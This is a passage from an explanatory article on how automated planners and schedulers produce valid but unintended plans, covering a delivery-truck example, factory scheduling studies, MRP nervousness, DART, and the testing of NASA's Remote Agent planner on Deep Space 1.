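# Unexpected plans from automated planners and schedulers in space and logistics

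## How automated planners work and how a valid plan can be wrong

Automated planning and scheduling is a branch of artificial intelligence that develops software to work out what to do and when. A planner chooses and orders actions to reach stated goals, while a scheduler assigns times and resources to activities already chosen. Many deployed systems do both, and people in the field often call them planners. Over the past four decades, such software has helped prepare Space Shuttles for launch, commanded spacecraft, and routed military cargo and delivery trucks. More recently, language-model agents (large language models that plan and act through software tools) have also begun to write plans.

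Operators give a planner rules, and the planner returns a plan that obeys them. A plan is unexpected if the operators did not foresee it, whether or not they accept it, and many unexpected plans are fine. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) observed in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* that automated solutions are often neither obvious nor immediately acceptable to users, because the software works directly on time, causes and resources and optimises measures that are hard to follow by eye. An unintended plan satisfies every rule in the software, but the operators would have rejected it had they foreseen it.

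### What goes in and what comes out

A planner needs a starting state, one or more goals, and a domain model, which describes the available actions, their effects and the rules they must obey. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) defines a planning problem as a triple $(D, s_0, g)$, where $D$ is the domain model, $s_0$ is the starting state and $g$ is the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, "drive to the depot" might require a loaded truck at the warehouse, and its effect is a loaded truck at the depot. A plan is a sequence of actions from $D$. Applying them in order to $s_0$ produces the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the plan solves the problem if $s_n$ satisfies $g$.

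This definition does not include what the operators want, so they have to express it through $D$, $s_0$ or $g$, or through an objective, which is a quantity for the planner to minimize or maximize.

A constraint is a rule in the domain model that every plan must satisfy, while a preference is something operators would like more or less of. The planner that Cesta and colleagues built for Mars Express, a European orbiter, had to handle both. One constraint was that the spacecraft must have four hours of uplink (time for receiving commands from Earth) in every 24 hours. Operators also preferred the uplink windows to be as regular as possible, about one every 20 hours. A plan is valid if it satisfies every constraint in the domain model, even if it does badly on the preferences.

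Rabideau, Engelhardt and Chien (2000), in *Using Generic Preferences to Incrementally Improve Plan Quality*, describe how their planning system, ASPEN, scores plans. It gives each preference a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the quality of a plan is the weighted average $\sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$. An activity with a deadline at the sixth hour might score 1 if it ends by then, with the score falling steadily to 0 at the seventh. They also explain why a modeller shouldn't turn every preference into a constraint. Draining a robot's battery completely is risky and shortens its life, but a hard constraint against it would exclude every plan for a job that needs the whole charge.

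Once a plan exists, software called the executive carries it out by issuing commands and checking their results. If the state of the world differs from the prediction, the system may need to change the plan during operations, which is called replanning.

### Three ways to search

Three search methods recur in the published cases, and a small scheduling problem shows how they differ. A loading dock handles one truck at a time. Truck A needs the dock for an hour, any time between 09:00 and 11:00. Truck B also needs an hour but can only start at 09:00.

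Backtracking search builds a plan one choice at a time and undoes choices when it gets stuck. It might put A at 09:00, find no room for B, then move A to 10:00 and put B at 09:00. The planner in Remote Agent, the NASA software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for about two days in 1999, searched this way. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) points out that some inputs will always have a plan that the planner cannot find before the time limit.

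Iterative repair starts from a complete but flawed schedule and fixes one conflict (a violated constraint) at a time. Here both trucks start at 09:00, so the program detects the conflict and moves A to 10:00. ASPEN usually repairs a conflict by moving, adding or deleting an activity, and it continues until no conflicts remain or time runs out. *Rescheduling with Iterative Repair* applied the method to Space Shuttle ground processing, where keeping the new schedule close to the old one was a goal in its own right. The method also suits replanning. In *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000), new readings, such as the battery level, go straight into the current plan, and the software projects their consequences and repairs any conflicts that appear. Iterative repair is not guaranteed to succeed, because it can retry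 changes that did not help and never reach the combination that would have worked.

Greedy placement takes activities in priority order, gives each one a slot that is still open, and never goes back. If truck A has the higher priority and takes 09:00, truck B gets no slot. If the priorities were swapped, both trucks would fit. The scheduler for the Perseverance Mars rover works this way. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) attribute the choice to the rover's slow computer. Their conservative estimate for one run was already 60 seconds, and backtracking would have made it significantly longer. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) summed up the method on a slide as finding a good spot for an activity and moving on to the next.

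The choice of method matters for unexpected plans because the constraints usually allow many valid plans, and the search determines which one the planner returns.

### A truck that leaves at five

Suppose a delivery is due by 09:00 at a depot that opens at 08:00, and the drive takes 60 minutes. The driver can start from 05:00, and the operators ask the planner to minimise finishing time but don't include the depot's opening time. If $t$ is the departure time in hours, the truck arrives at $t+1$, and the only constraints are $t \geq 5$ and $t+1 \leq 9$. The earliest finish comes from $t = 5$, so the planner sends the truck at 05:00 and it arrives at 06:00, two hours before the depot opens.

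This plan is valid because the domain model contains no opening hours. In the model, the delivery is complete at 06:00, but the actual driver finds the gate locked.

The operators add the opening hours. Delivery can now happen no earlier than 08:00, so the finishing time becomes $\max(t+1, 8)$. They run the planner again and it still sends the truck at 05:00. The truck then has to wait two hours, which the objective does not penalize. Every departure between 05:00 and 07:00 now gives the same finishing time, and this planner returns the earliest of them.

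To cure that, the operators have to put a price on waiting. With a charge of $w$ per hour, the planner minimises

$$\max(t+1,\, 8) + w \cdot \max(0,\, 7-t)$$

and for any $w$ above zero the best departure is 07:00. The locked gate came from a missing constraint, and the two-hour wait came from a missing preference. A constraint that forbade waiting altogether would also have worked on this particular morning. But on a day when the truck has to be out of the warehouse by 06:00, it would leave the planner with no plan at all.

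If the planner had broken ties by choosing the latest of the equally good departures, the truck would have left at 07:00 once someone had added the opening hours. Nobody would have learned that the preference was missing, at least until somebody replaced the search routine.

Users of real routing software report similar results. In the forum post *Does `cost_per_second` include waiting time?*, a user of the GraphHopper routing service described a vehicle that finished one job at 14:15 and then stood idle for 45 minutes until the next. The software had fixed the vehicle's departure at its earliest start, and the user suspected that the cost setting covered only driving time. A second vehicle apparently cost more than the wait, although the customers would happily have paid for one. In a post titled *TSPTW*, a user of Google's OR-Tools had minimised travel time and got a route with 938 units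 of travel and a total duration of 2,660. Sometimes the assumption is explicit. In *Vehicle Routing Problem with Time Windows (CVRPTW)*, an example model from the software vendor Hexaly, every truck leaves the depot at time 0 and waits if it arrives early.

### What "the planner failed" can mean

Reports use the word "failure" for at least four different things, and they call for different remedies.

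One kind of wrong plan breaks a requirement. Smith and colleagues called a plan correct if it commands the spacecraft in line with the accepted requirements. They reasoned that if the domain model entails those requirements and the planner enforces the model, every plan will be correct. A plan that breaks a requirement therefore indicates either a bug in the planner or a requirement missing from the model. In both cases the requirement is written down, so the plan can be checked by a test oracle, a program that automatically decides whether an output meets written requirements.

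A valid but unintended plan is harder to catch because it may not break any written requirement. An oracle can find the 06:00 arrival if the delivery contract specifies opening hours, but not if the depot's eight o'clock opening is only common knowledge at the firm. In the first case, the plan is valid, unintended and in breach of a requirement, so the categories can overlap. Other automated checks have the same weakness. A plan validator checks a plan against a domain model, so it passes the 06:00 arrival if it uses the same model that omits the opening hours. A model checker searches for any behaviour the model allows that breaks a stated property, but somebody has to state that property first.

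Even rules that people have written down may not be in the domain model. On Mars Express, maintenance windows had to be two to five orbits apart, and Cesta and colleagues put that rule in the solver's code. A check against the domain model alone would have missed a violation of that rule.

In a convergence failure, the planner finds no plan within its time limit. The nearest equivalent in greedy placement is an activity that the scheduler leaves out. Operators notice these failures quickly but may struggle to explain them. Agrawal and colleagues found that when a scheduler puts an activity in a bad place, the user can usually work out the missing constraint by looking at the schedule. When an activity is absent, the user has no such clue, and the cause may be a combination of constraints or something the scheduler placed earlier.

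The remaining possibility is that a sound plan fails during execution, as when the truck leaves at 07:00 and gets a puncture. Cesta and colleagues note that a valid plan can be brittle in execution because of conditions that nobody could model in advance. The fault may lie in the executive, the hardware or bad luck. But if the drive modelled as 60 minutes takes 90 every weekday, the error is in the model rather than the execution.

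*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), which covers planning models drafted by a language model, makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates cases where the planner finds no plan, cases where users reject the plan, and cases where the plan fails in the actual environment.

### Four causes

For unintended plans, four causes are enough to sort most cases.

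| Cause | In the truck example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The model has no opening hours | Add the rule |
| Wrong constraint | The model has the depot opening at 06:00 | Correct the rule |
| Missing preference | Waiting costs nothing | Put a cost on waiting |
| Input different from what operators believed | The order file still names yesterday's depot | Correct the file and check it before each run |

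Shrinah and Eder warn that inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate domain models can lead to unsafe or unrealistic plans. These faults include missing and wrong constraints. If a wrong constraint is too strict, it rules out good plans, and operators are more likely to see the planner fail to converge.

A domain model can lack a preference even when every rule in it is true. Rabideau and colleagues described "undesirable, yet executable plans" that satisfy the goals. Their example is a robot whose plan includes pointless movements but ends with the robot in the right position. Each movement is possible and harmless, and no rule forbids it.

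An input can be wrong even when the domain model and the preferences are both correct. To distinguish a wrong input from a wrong constraint, operators can ask whether the same error would recur the next day. The domain model carries over from one run to the next, so a wrong opening time will affect every delivery to that depot, while an out-of-date order file affects only one day's plan. Causes can also combine or hide one another. In the truck example, the operators could see the missing preference only after they had dealt with the missing constraint.

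### Where the cases come from

The evidence comes from anomaly reports, official inquiries, press coverage and papers by the engineers who built the systems. The engineers' papers are the most detailed, and some describe bugs frankly, but the engineers choose what to include. People file anomaly reports only for events they consider serious enough. Inquiries and press coverage generally follow plans that have cost a lot of money or upset a lot of people.

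The record for spacecraft is also small. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) notes that relatively few planners had flown on space missions, and describes three that came before Perseverance's. Remote Agent ran for about 48 hours in total, the planner on the Earth Observing One satellite for over a dozen years, and the one on IPEX, a miniature satellite, for about fourteen months. Planners on the ground have been more common.

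The documents mostly omit plans that somebody quietly corrected, because people rarely write up a ten-minute fix. For example, an operator sees the truck leaving at 05:00, adds the opening hours and runs the planner again. Such corrections are a normal part of building a domain model. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* notes that users may not be aware of certain constraints until they review the finished plans. They are also easy to make wherever people review plans before use, as they did with MAPGEN, the ground tool that helped plan the Mars rovers' days from 2004.

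Many staff don't write such things down even when their organisation asks them to. NASA requires managers to share lessons from their projects through an agency-wide database. Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002) reports that congressional auditors found only 23 percent of the managers they surveyed had ever entered anything, partly because managers were reluctant to discuss past mistakes. Ten years later NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, found that project managers still rarely consulted the database or contributed to it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* reports that across 28 space projects, 57 percent of project managers had used the system at all and 43 percent had contributed.

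Those surveys covered all kinds of lessons, so they don't measure how many planner incidents went unrecorded. They do give a reason not to infer from a short list of published cases that unintended plans are rare. The list can't be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody counted the plans that operators disliked and fixed. The published cases lean towards plans that a system carried out and plans that a test team was looking for.

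## Factory and military schedulers, 1980 to 2000

When scheduling software reached factories in the 1980s, the people who had drawn up schedules by hand still worked there and could reject the software's schedules. Researchers who watched them work recorded what they changed and why. Military planners got similar tools around 1990, mainly for moving troops and cargo, but much less is public about the individual plans.

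### ISIS and the turbine blade plant

ISIS was an experimental scheduler from Carnegie Mellon University, designed around a plant that made steam turbine blades. The plant was a job shop, where orders take different routes through shared machines. ISIS covered an area with 100 to 200 orders in process at any time. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983) calculated in *ISIS* that even ten orders going through five operations, with one machine per operation, can be scheduled in $(10!)^5$ ways, or more than $10^{32}$.

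The plant's human scheduler spent 10 to 20 percent of his time scheduling and the rest talking to colleagues to find out what else should affect an order. Every department received the proposed schedule, and any recipient could reply with information that changed it. For example, a tool might be unavailable, a machine might have broken down, or a floor supervisor might want the job on a different machine.

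Commercial systems of the time mostly checked capacity and due dates in weekly or monthly runs, which the plant found unacceptable. Fox and colleagues tried to put the rest of the scheduler's information into the model. They called all of it "constraints", although many items, such as low cost or a supervisor's favourite machine, were preferences. A constraint in ISIS could come with acceptable alternatives, such as a later due date, and a score for each. *Constraint Guided Scheduling*, a later history of the Carnegie Mellon work, explains that the alternatives were necessary because the demands on a factory conflict and there may be no schedule that meets them all.

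ISIS compared partial schedules by scoring each one from 0 to 2 on every relevant constraint. A score of 0 ruled the schedule out, 1 was neutral and 2 meant full support. The schedule's rating was the average of these scores, weighted by importance, and ISIS accepted any finished schedule rated above 1.

The team tested several versions on a model of part of the plant, starting with an empty shop and 85 representative orders spread over two years. The first version used a beam search, which builds a schedule one decision at a time and keeps only the best-rated partial schedules at each step. Its schedule took 903 days and finished 68 of the 85 orders late. The schedule was poor because a bottleneck in the final straightening area, near the end of the route, did not affect the ratings until the search had already fixed the early steps.

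The best version began with a capacity analysis, which worked out the earliest start and latest finish for each operation. It also tentatively reserved as much time as was available on each machine, rather than the earliest free slot. Late orders fell to 14 and the total time to 565.8 days. Fox and colleagues credit the capacity analysis, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the new way of reserving machine time.

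The plant never ran on the bad schedule, but the case is still useful because none of the usual causes explains it well. The model already included the due dates and the straightening machines, and the remedy was to improve the search rather than add another fact about the plant.

ISIS also let users overrule it by adding and removing machine reservations by hand. If a new reservation clashed with an old one, the new one took precedence, and ISIS listed the resulting changes and any constraints the user's decision violated.

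### What the schedulers knew

In *A review of the applicability of OR and AI scheduling techniques*, Wiers (1997) found that operations research and artificial intelligence had run into largely similar problems in applying their scheduling techniques, often without reference to each other. McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott had offered an early explanation in their 1988 paper *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*. Drawing on a preliminary field study, they argued that the theory applied only to shops that were basically static and behaved like the models.

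McKay then carried out two six-month field studies of schedulers, whose findings Wiers and McKay (2006) describe in *The human factor in planning and scheduling*. The scheduler at a circuit-board factory kept several schedules at once: a political one for the world to see, a realistic one, an idealistic one, and an optimistic one that he passed on to the line by word of mouth. He used more than a hundred rules of thumb to anticipate trouble. He also tried to influence how much capacity he had and how much customers ordered, rather than treating these limits as fixed.

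Some of what schedulers knew would have been awkward to put in any model. One decision depended on a crew's attitude during training, which mattered for a single job on a single shift. In another case, the scheduler kept critical jobs away from a worker with an alcohol problem, and a firm that recorded this in a database might be sued. About 30 percent of the extra information that schedulers used could not easily, or legally, go into a computer. The rest could have, at least in principle, but someone would have had to keep it up to date.

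Wiers and McKay list ten unstated assumptions common in mathematical scheduling. One is that it makes no difference whether a job runs on a Monday or just before a holiday. Another is that jobs can be late. Algorithms that minimise lateness rely on this, but some customers can't wait. When an assumption fails, the software may return a schedule that the factory cannot carry out, usually because the model lacks a constraint. Human schedulers also rejected workable schedules that would have used the factory's resources badly. In these cases, the model is usually missing a preference.

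### How often they overrode the software, and whether they were right

In the most extreme report, schedulers at one site started each day by deleting the software's plan and making their own. MacCarthy (2006) summarises a broader 1994 survey of smaller British manufacturers by Halsall and colleagues in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*. Many of the firms had to adjust or override their schedules frequently because conditions inside and outside the firm kept changing. The summary does not give an override rate.

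A later study suggests that not every override is evidence of a bad model. In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008), Fransoo and Wiers chose a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately, then compared its recommendations with the planners' decisions. The planners still largely ignored the recommendations, and did so more when the problem was more complex, even though one would expect a computer to help most with complex problems.

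Trust may be part of the reason. Wiers and McKay cite experiments by Muir and Moray on a simulated industrial process, in which any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it didn't affect overall performance. A scheduler who has seen one impossible job in a plan may well stop reading the rest. Wiers also studied four schedulers at a truck manufacturer and found that some of their own interventions helped in the short term but did harm later. The four behaved quite differently from one another, although they controlled equal production units.

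Drawing on consulting work in Australasia, Portougal and Robb pointed out in *Production Scheduling Theory* that the order of jobs is seldom important when products take less time to make than the planning period. When production takes longer, managers can often negotiate for enough capacity to make scheduling fairly easy. In such factories, overriding the software's plan might have done no harm, and the plan itself might not have gained much.

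There is still little research on these questions. In *Marrying math and mind*, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) found 59,404 articles on production planning published since 2000. Only 856 of them, about 1.4 percent, discussed the role of humans.

### Schedule nervousness

Schedulers also complained about plans that were fine on their own but different from last week's. Schedule nervousness is a planning system's tendency to rearrange a whole plan after a small change in input. The problem is well known in material requirements planning (MRP), in which software starts from the products a factory must deliver and works out which parts it must make or buy, and when.

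The effect appears in a very small problem. Suppose placing an order costs 100 and holding one unit for one period costs 1. Demand is 50 units now, 50 next period and 49 the period after. Combining orders saves on ordering costs, but the buyer then has to store the goods.

Ordering all 149 units now costs 248, and no other plan is cheaper. That total includes 100 for the order, 50 to hold the second period's units for one period, and 98 to hold the last 49 for two. The last demand then rises from 49 to 51.

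| Plan | Cost if the last demand is 49 | Cost if the last demand is 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Order everything now | **248** | 252 |
| Order 50 now and the rest next period | 249 | 251 |
| Order 100 now and the rest in the last period | 250 | **250** |

The cheapest plan is now to order 100 units today and 51 later. Adding two units of demand two periods away has cut today's order from 149 to 100. When the last demand is 50, all three plans cost 250, so a tiny change in either direction changes which one is cheapest.

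The planner correctly minimised the cost it was given, which didn't include the trouble of changing the plan. But the supplier was expecting an order for 149 units and may have hired a truck for them. If the supplier also uses MRP, the smaller order changes the input to its own plan, which may then change too. MacCarthy lists high stock levels and unpredictability among the results of nervousness.

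Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier, had a broader form of the problem. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes how the company struggled to deliver on time although its planners kept rescheduling open orders and updating lead times. The article attributes this to instability in hierarchical planning systems, where decisions at one level set the limits for the next. It doesn't record a case of two units upsetting an order.

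A common remedy is a frozen period, during which the planner may not change orders. In the example, if the firm had already frozen today's order at 149 units when the last demand rose to 51, it would need a second order for two units. That would bring the total cost to 348, which is 98 more than the cheapest plan. Two spare units in stock would have covered the increase for a holding cost of only 4, but a factory with thousands of parts would need spares of many of them.

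A penalty for change is more flexible. Suppose the planner adds a penalty of 1 for every unit by which today's order differs from the one already announced. Cutting the order to 100 now costs 250 plus a penalty of 49, while raising it to 151 costs 252 plus a penalty of 2. The planner raises it, and the firm's actual spending is 252, only 2 more than the minimum.

The size of the penalty matters, however. Any charge above about 0.04 per unit prevents the big cut. Above 48, the planner leaves the order at 149 and places the expensive second order, just as if the period were frozen. A charge well below 48 can also do harm. If the customer cancels the last 49 units, a planner with a charge of 3 per unit will still order them, because keeping the order at 149 costs 248 in ordering and holding, while cutting it to 100 costs 150 plus a penalty of 147. (These figures leave out the price of the goods,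 which would make the unwanted units look worse.) With a charge of 1, the planner would have cut the order.

In 1983, Fox and colleagues included "shop stability" among the constraints for ISIS because people need time to pass on a change and prepare for it. According to MacCarthy, human schedulers also often try to change the existing schedule as little as possible when something goes wrong. MAPGEN later limited changes to existing plans too.

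### DART and the Gulf crisis

*Artificial intelligence and operations research* (Gomes, 2000) traces linear programming, a method for finding the best quantities under linear constraints, to the planning of military deployments and logistics. By 1990 the United States kept its deployment plans in large databases. Each entry described a unit or its cargo, where it would start, and where and when it had to arrive.

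The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped staff edit and test such a plan. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sponsored it together with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, and American planners used it during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Its main check was whether the available aircraft, ships and ports could deliver everything by the required date. The software simulated the movements and displayed the shortfalls. Planners then changed the dates, the loads or the means of transport and ran the simulation again.

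DART therefore had a narrower job than ISIS. Commanders and their staffs decided which forces to send, and the software worked out whether and when they could get there. A feasible result meant the deployment fitted the transport data, but it did not show that the data was correct or that the force was the right one. The main gain was speed, since planners could compare alternatives in the time older systems needed for one. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's previous thirty years of spending on artificial intelligence, but that claim does not indicate how often DART's plans needed correcting.

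DARPA and Rome Laboratory also ran a wider planning initiative in the 1990s, which included research on software that would generate more of the plan itself. One product was ITAS, a prototype airlift scheduler that ran on a laptop and let users shape the schedule through an interactive display. Its developers at the Kestrel Institute derived the scheduling program from a formal specification. This method can also produce a proof that the code is correct, though the proof covers only the rules in the specification.

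Other military research tried to connect choosing actions with finding resources for them. If a planner finishes before a scheduler checks the resources, the plan may not fit them, and the planner has to start again. The Robotics Institute's *Integrated Planning and Scheduling* says this back-and-forth can make military campaigns longer and more wasteful. The Carnegie Mellon group and the research institute SRI built a joint planner and scheduler for air operations in which the two parts exchanged more information.

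There appears to be no public record of a specific unintended plan from DART. Staff reviewed and edited its output before anything moved, so bad drafts may have gone unrecorded.

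## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, 1998 to 1999

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to try out twelve new technologies, including Remote Agent, the first artificial intelligence software to control a NASA spacecraft. The spacecraft would start carrying out a plan before anyone on Earth had checked it, whereas DART's users could review a deployment before anything moved. Remote Agent's team therefore had to catch bad plans beforehand, by testing the planner on the ground with as many realistic problems as they could.

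Besides a planner and an executive, Remote Agent had a diagnosis program that used sensor readings to identify which components had failed. When the executive needed a plan, it put the spacecraft in an idle state and sent the planner a description of the spacecraft's condition. Some goals came from a mission profile, a file written on the ground. Others came from the navigation software, which selected asteroids to photograph so that the spacecraft could work out its position. The planner also got estimates of how long each turn would take from the attitude control software.

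Smith and colleagues tested for both convergence failures and incorrect plans. An incorrect plan could endanger the spacecraft, while a convergence failure would only delay the experiment, because the spacecraft could stay idle indefinitely without harm.

### Choosing the tests

Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the length of a turn. Many of these could take any value in a wide range, so a test engineer picked a few values for each, preferring those where the planner's behaviour seemed likely to change. These values still allowed roughly 30 billion combinations, before operating rules excluded some.

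The team settled for pairwise testing, in which each allowed combination of values for any two parameters appears in at least one test. With $k$ parameters of $v$ values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to $(v/2)\log_2 k$, so adding parameters adds few tests. Remote Agent needed only 126.

A made-up example shows what this method can miss. Suppose the engine takes 10 or 30 minutes to start, a turn takes 10 or 30 minutes, and the next photography session is 50 or 90 minutes away. The planner gets into trouble only if the start-up and the turn together don't fit before the session. There are eight combinations, and these four tests cover every pair:

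| Engine start-up | Turn | Time until session | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 10 min | 90 min | 20 min |
| 10 min | 30 min | 50 min | 40 min |
| 30 min | 10 min | 50 min | 40 min |
| 30 min | 30 min | 90 min | 60 min |

All four combinations in the table pass. They cover every pair of values in the one combination that fails (30 and 30 minutes with a session 50 minutes away), but don't include that combination itself. The other four combinations would also have covered every pair, and they include the failing one, so whether pairwise testing catches a bug like this is a matter of luck.

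Failures in the pairwise tests were also hard to diagnose, because each test differed in several ways from the baseline, an input known to produce a valid plan. The team therefore added 119 tests that each changed only one value from the baseline. If one of these failed, the engineers knew which value had triggered the failure, and could then check whether the same bug explained failures in pairwise tests that used that value.

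Another 22 tests checked the planner's interfaces with other software. Smith and colleagues report a total of 289 cases, though the sets they list add up to 267. The project's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives a total of about 269.

### Checking the plans

One test oracle simply checked whether the planner had produced a plan in time. Checking that the plan was correct took more work. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, explain how they loaded each plan into a database and turned the rules into queries. One rule said that whenever the ion engine stopped idling, it had to start thrusting immediately. In first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some members of a group, this is

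$$\forall x\,[\text{Idle}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Thrust}(y) \land \text{meets}(x,y))]$$

For every idle period $x$ in the plan, there must be a thrust period $y$ that begins exactly when $x$ ends. The database only has to look up the idle periods and find a matching thrust period for each. Checking is much easier than planning because the plan already contains the activities, and a typical plan took about two minutes to check.

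The domain model contained more than 200 timing constraints, which a translator automatically turned into queries. The team could rerun the translator when the modellers changed a constraint. The planner also recorded which constraints were the reasons for each activity, and the oracle compared those reasons with its own findings. Feather and Smith tested the oracle by planting errors in good plans and checking whether it caught them.

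They also wanted the oracle to report more than a pass or a fail. A plan with no idle periods satisfies the rule above without testing it, so the oracle reported such cases separately. In the other cases, it listed the activities that satisfied each rule.

These queries could show that the planner had followed its domain model, but not that the model was correct. Similarly, a validator that lacks the depot's opening hours passes the 06:00 delivery. Smith and colleagues wrote that "there is little point in validating the model against itself".

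They therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in first-order logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed the English versions. An engineer who knows nothing about the planner's language can still confirm, for instance, that the camera must point at an asteroid for the whole exposure. If the modeller only required it to point there at the start, the oracle will catch a plan that turns the spacecraft away halfway through.

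Smith also added a check for errors made in translating rules into the planner's language. That language was so restrictive that modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several pieces. If they lost something in the split, a plan could satisfy every piece and still violate the original rule. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could often write the original rule as a single query.

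Smith and colleagues admitted that the method was not foolproof, because the requirements could be incomplete or their English versions could be wrong. If neither the modellers nor the reviewing engineers thought of a rule, both specifications would lack it.

### What the tests found and what they cost

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by type and by the tests that exposed them. In this table, "search engine" means the planner's search software, and "other means" refers to the interface tests and chance discoveries during development.

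| Type of bug | Found by changing one value | Found only by pairwise tests | Found by other means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Search engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

Changing one value at a time exposed most of the bugs. The pairwise tests found only 25 more, but 12 of those were convergence bugs, more than a third of all the bugs of that type. Smith and colleagues suggest that convergence failures often occur when several constraints interact, so a single unusual value is less likely to trigger them.

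Together the two sets caught 88 percent of the known convergence and correctness bugs, but only half of the other known bugs. Nobody knew how many bugs were left, and Smith and colleagues said they had no objective measure of how reliable the delivered planner was.

The team repeated the tests for each new release of the software, and each round took nearly six work-weeks, or about ten cases per working day. Running the tests took only about half a day of that. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three weeks, because the domain model, mission profile and file formats kept changing, sometimes without notice. If a tester missed a change, the planner received an unintended input, and the test could pass or fail for the wrong reason.

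Engineers spent most of the remaining time working out what the results meant. The oracles showed that a requirement had failed but not why. Incorrect plans were fairly easy to diagnose, since the engineer could inspect the plan and the oracle had marked the offending part. Reviewing these took two or three days per round. When the planner had produced no plan, the engineer had to read a trace of the search or compare it with the trace of a similar case that had worked. This took eight to ten days, and fifty such failures might come from anywhere between one and fifty bugs.

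Faster computers would have done little about this, though they might have helped on the most realistic test equipment, which used spare flight hardware and could not run faster than real time. The team completed only ten tests on that equipment in four weeks.

### The camera that had to stay on

The tests concentrated on variations of two scenarios that the team expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999, two months before the experiment, Deep Space 1's managers objected to the six-day plan. As Nayak, Bernard and colleagues recount in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the plan switched the probe's camera off three times, and the managers worried about the thermal effects. They also wanted only about 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine instead of four days, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July.

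The camera plan was valid but unintended, and the team had been testing with that scenario for well over a year. People who knew the spacecraft found the problem when they looked at what the planner was going to make it do.

The obvious fix was to add the missing constraint, but it was late to change the software. Since January, every proposed change had needed approval from a board of senior team members. The board turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because any fix would alter software that had already gone through several rounds of testing. An earlier version of *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), lists the inability to encode late changes among the project's lessons and cites the retesting each change required as the reason.

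The team instead used a fake fault from the six-day scenario, in which false sensor readings made the camera's switch appear to be stuck on. The executive would try to turn the camera off, fail, and ask for a new plan that left it on. The team had originally planned to end the fault partway through, but in the new two-day scenario they left it running throughout, so Remote Agent could never switch the camera off.

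Simulating a stuck camera gave the project what it wanted without changing the domain model, so anyone who reused the model without the simulated fault would have had the same trouble. This was a reasonable compromise for a two-day experiment. JPL's press release, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), correctly described the stuck camera as one of four simulated failures designed to test the software, but left out the other reason for simulating it.

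### What the tests missed

Compressing six days into two made the planning problem harder. The longer scenario had gaps between activities, which the planner could use to fit things in without undoing earlier choices. Without them, it had to backtrack and sometimes ran out of time. Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about this, writing in one place that the new profile exposed no new bugs and in another that it caused new convergence failures. Nayak and colleagues support the second version. They count 233 problem reports for the planner, 22 of which came in 1999, outside the formal tests. The vast majority of those 22 concerned a planner that was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time.

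Turns also caused trouble. The tests had assumed that a turn would last at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour, so testing better combinations of the same values would not have helped.

Another bug depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. These are the quantities in the example above, and the pairwise tests did miss the bug. The team found it by chance while integrating the software. An equation relating the three quantities would have shown exactly where to test, but the test generator did not use the domain model's structure.

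The team had no time to rebuild the test suite around the two-day scenario, so they concentrated on the variation that worried them most, when a fault might force Remote Agent to replan. They first designed the scenario to avoid the combinations known to cause trouble. Then they looked for boundary times, at which the structure of the plan would change.

If replanning ends just before a photography session, for example, the spacecraft may still have time to turn to the first asteroid. A minute later it may not, and the plan has to leave that asteroid out. Between two such cutoffs, the activities stay the same and only their times shift, so a few tests can cover a range of start times.

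The engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to find 25 boundaries by hand, then built 88 tests at, near and between them. These tests stood in for 172,800 possible start times, one for every second of the two days. They exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5 percent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes over the two days. The team wrote contingency procedures in case a replan fell in one of those gaps. The accuracy of the 0.5 percent estimate depends on the list of boundaries, and no program had checked that the list was complete.

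Smith and colleagues later worked out what testing a much wider range of goals would have required. Allowing up to three goals of each type would need about 140 parameters, but with three values for each parameter, 175 pairwise tests would be enough, fewer than the team had already been running. However, someone would have had to write software to generate the mission profiles, and many profiles would have contained impossible goals. When a planner correctly finds no plan for an impossible goal, the result looks the same as a convergence bug, so the engineers would have had even more failures to sort through.

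### An unfamiliar search

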